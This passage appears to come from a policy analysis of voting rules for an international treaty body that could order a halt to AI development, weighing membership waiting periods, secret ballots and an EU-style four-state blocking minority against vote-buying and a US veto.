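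To limit the influence of states recruited for their votes, the treaty could make new members wait a few years before voting, or count only the founders' votes, as Forethought's project would for major decisions. Both rules would make joining less attractive, and a halt needs as many members as possible. Secret ballots would prevent a buyer from checking how a state voted, but they would also hide each government's vote from its own citizens. Japan repeatedly asked for secret ballots at the Whaling Commission, and its opponents objected that they would conceal the effects of aid on voting. In 2011 the Commission adopted a narrower rule that required members to pay their fees from government bank accounts, so that other countries could not secretly pay for them.

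The last remedy is to copy the EU's requirement that a blocking minority include at least four states. This would formally end the American veto on any of the estimates, but the United States would need only three partners, and a government that can offer aid, chips or military protection could usually find them. If the EU counted as 27 members, any four of them could meet the requirement, whereas an EU with one vote would need three outside partners. If the United States failed to find three, the body could order a halt in American data centres over the objection of the only government able to enforce it there.
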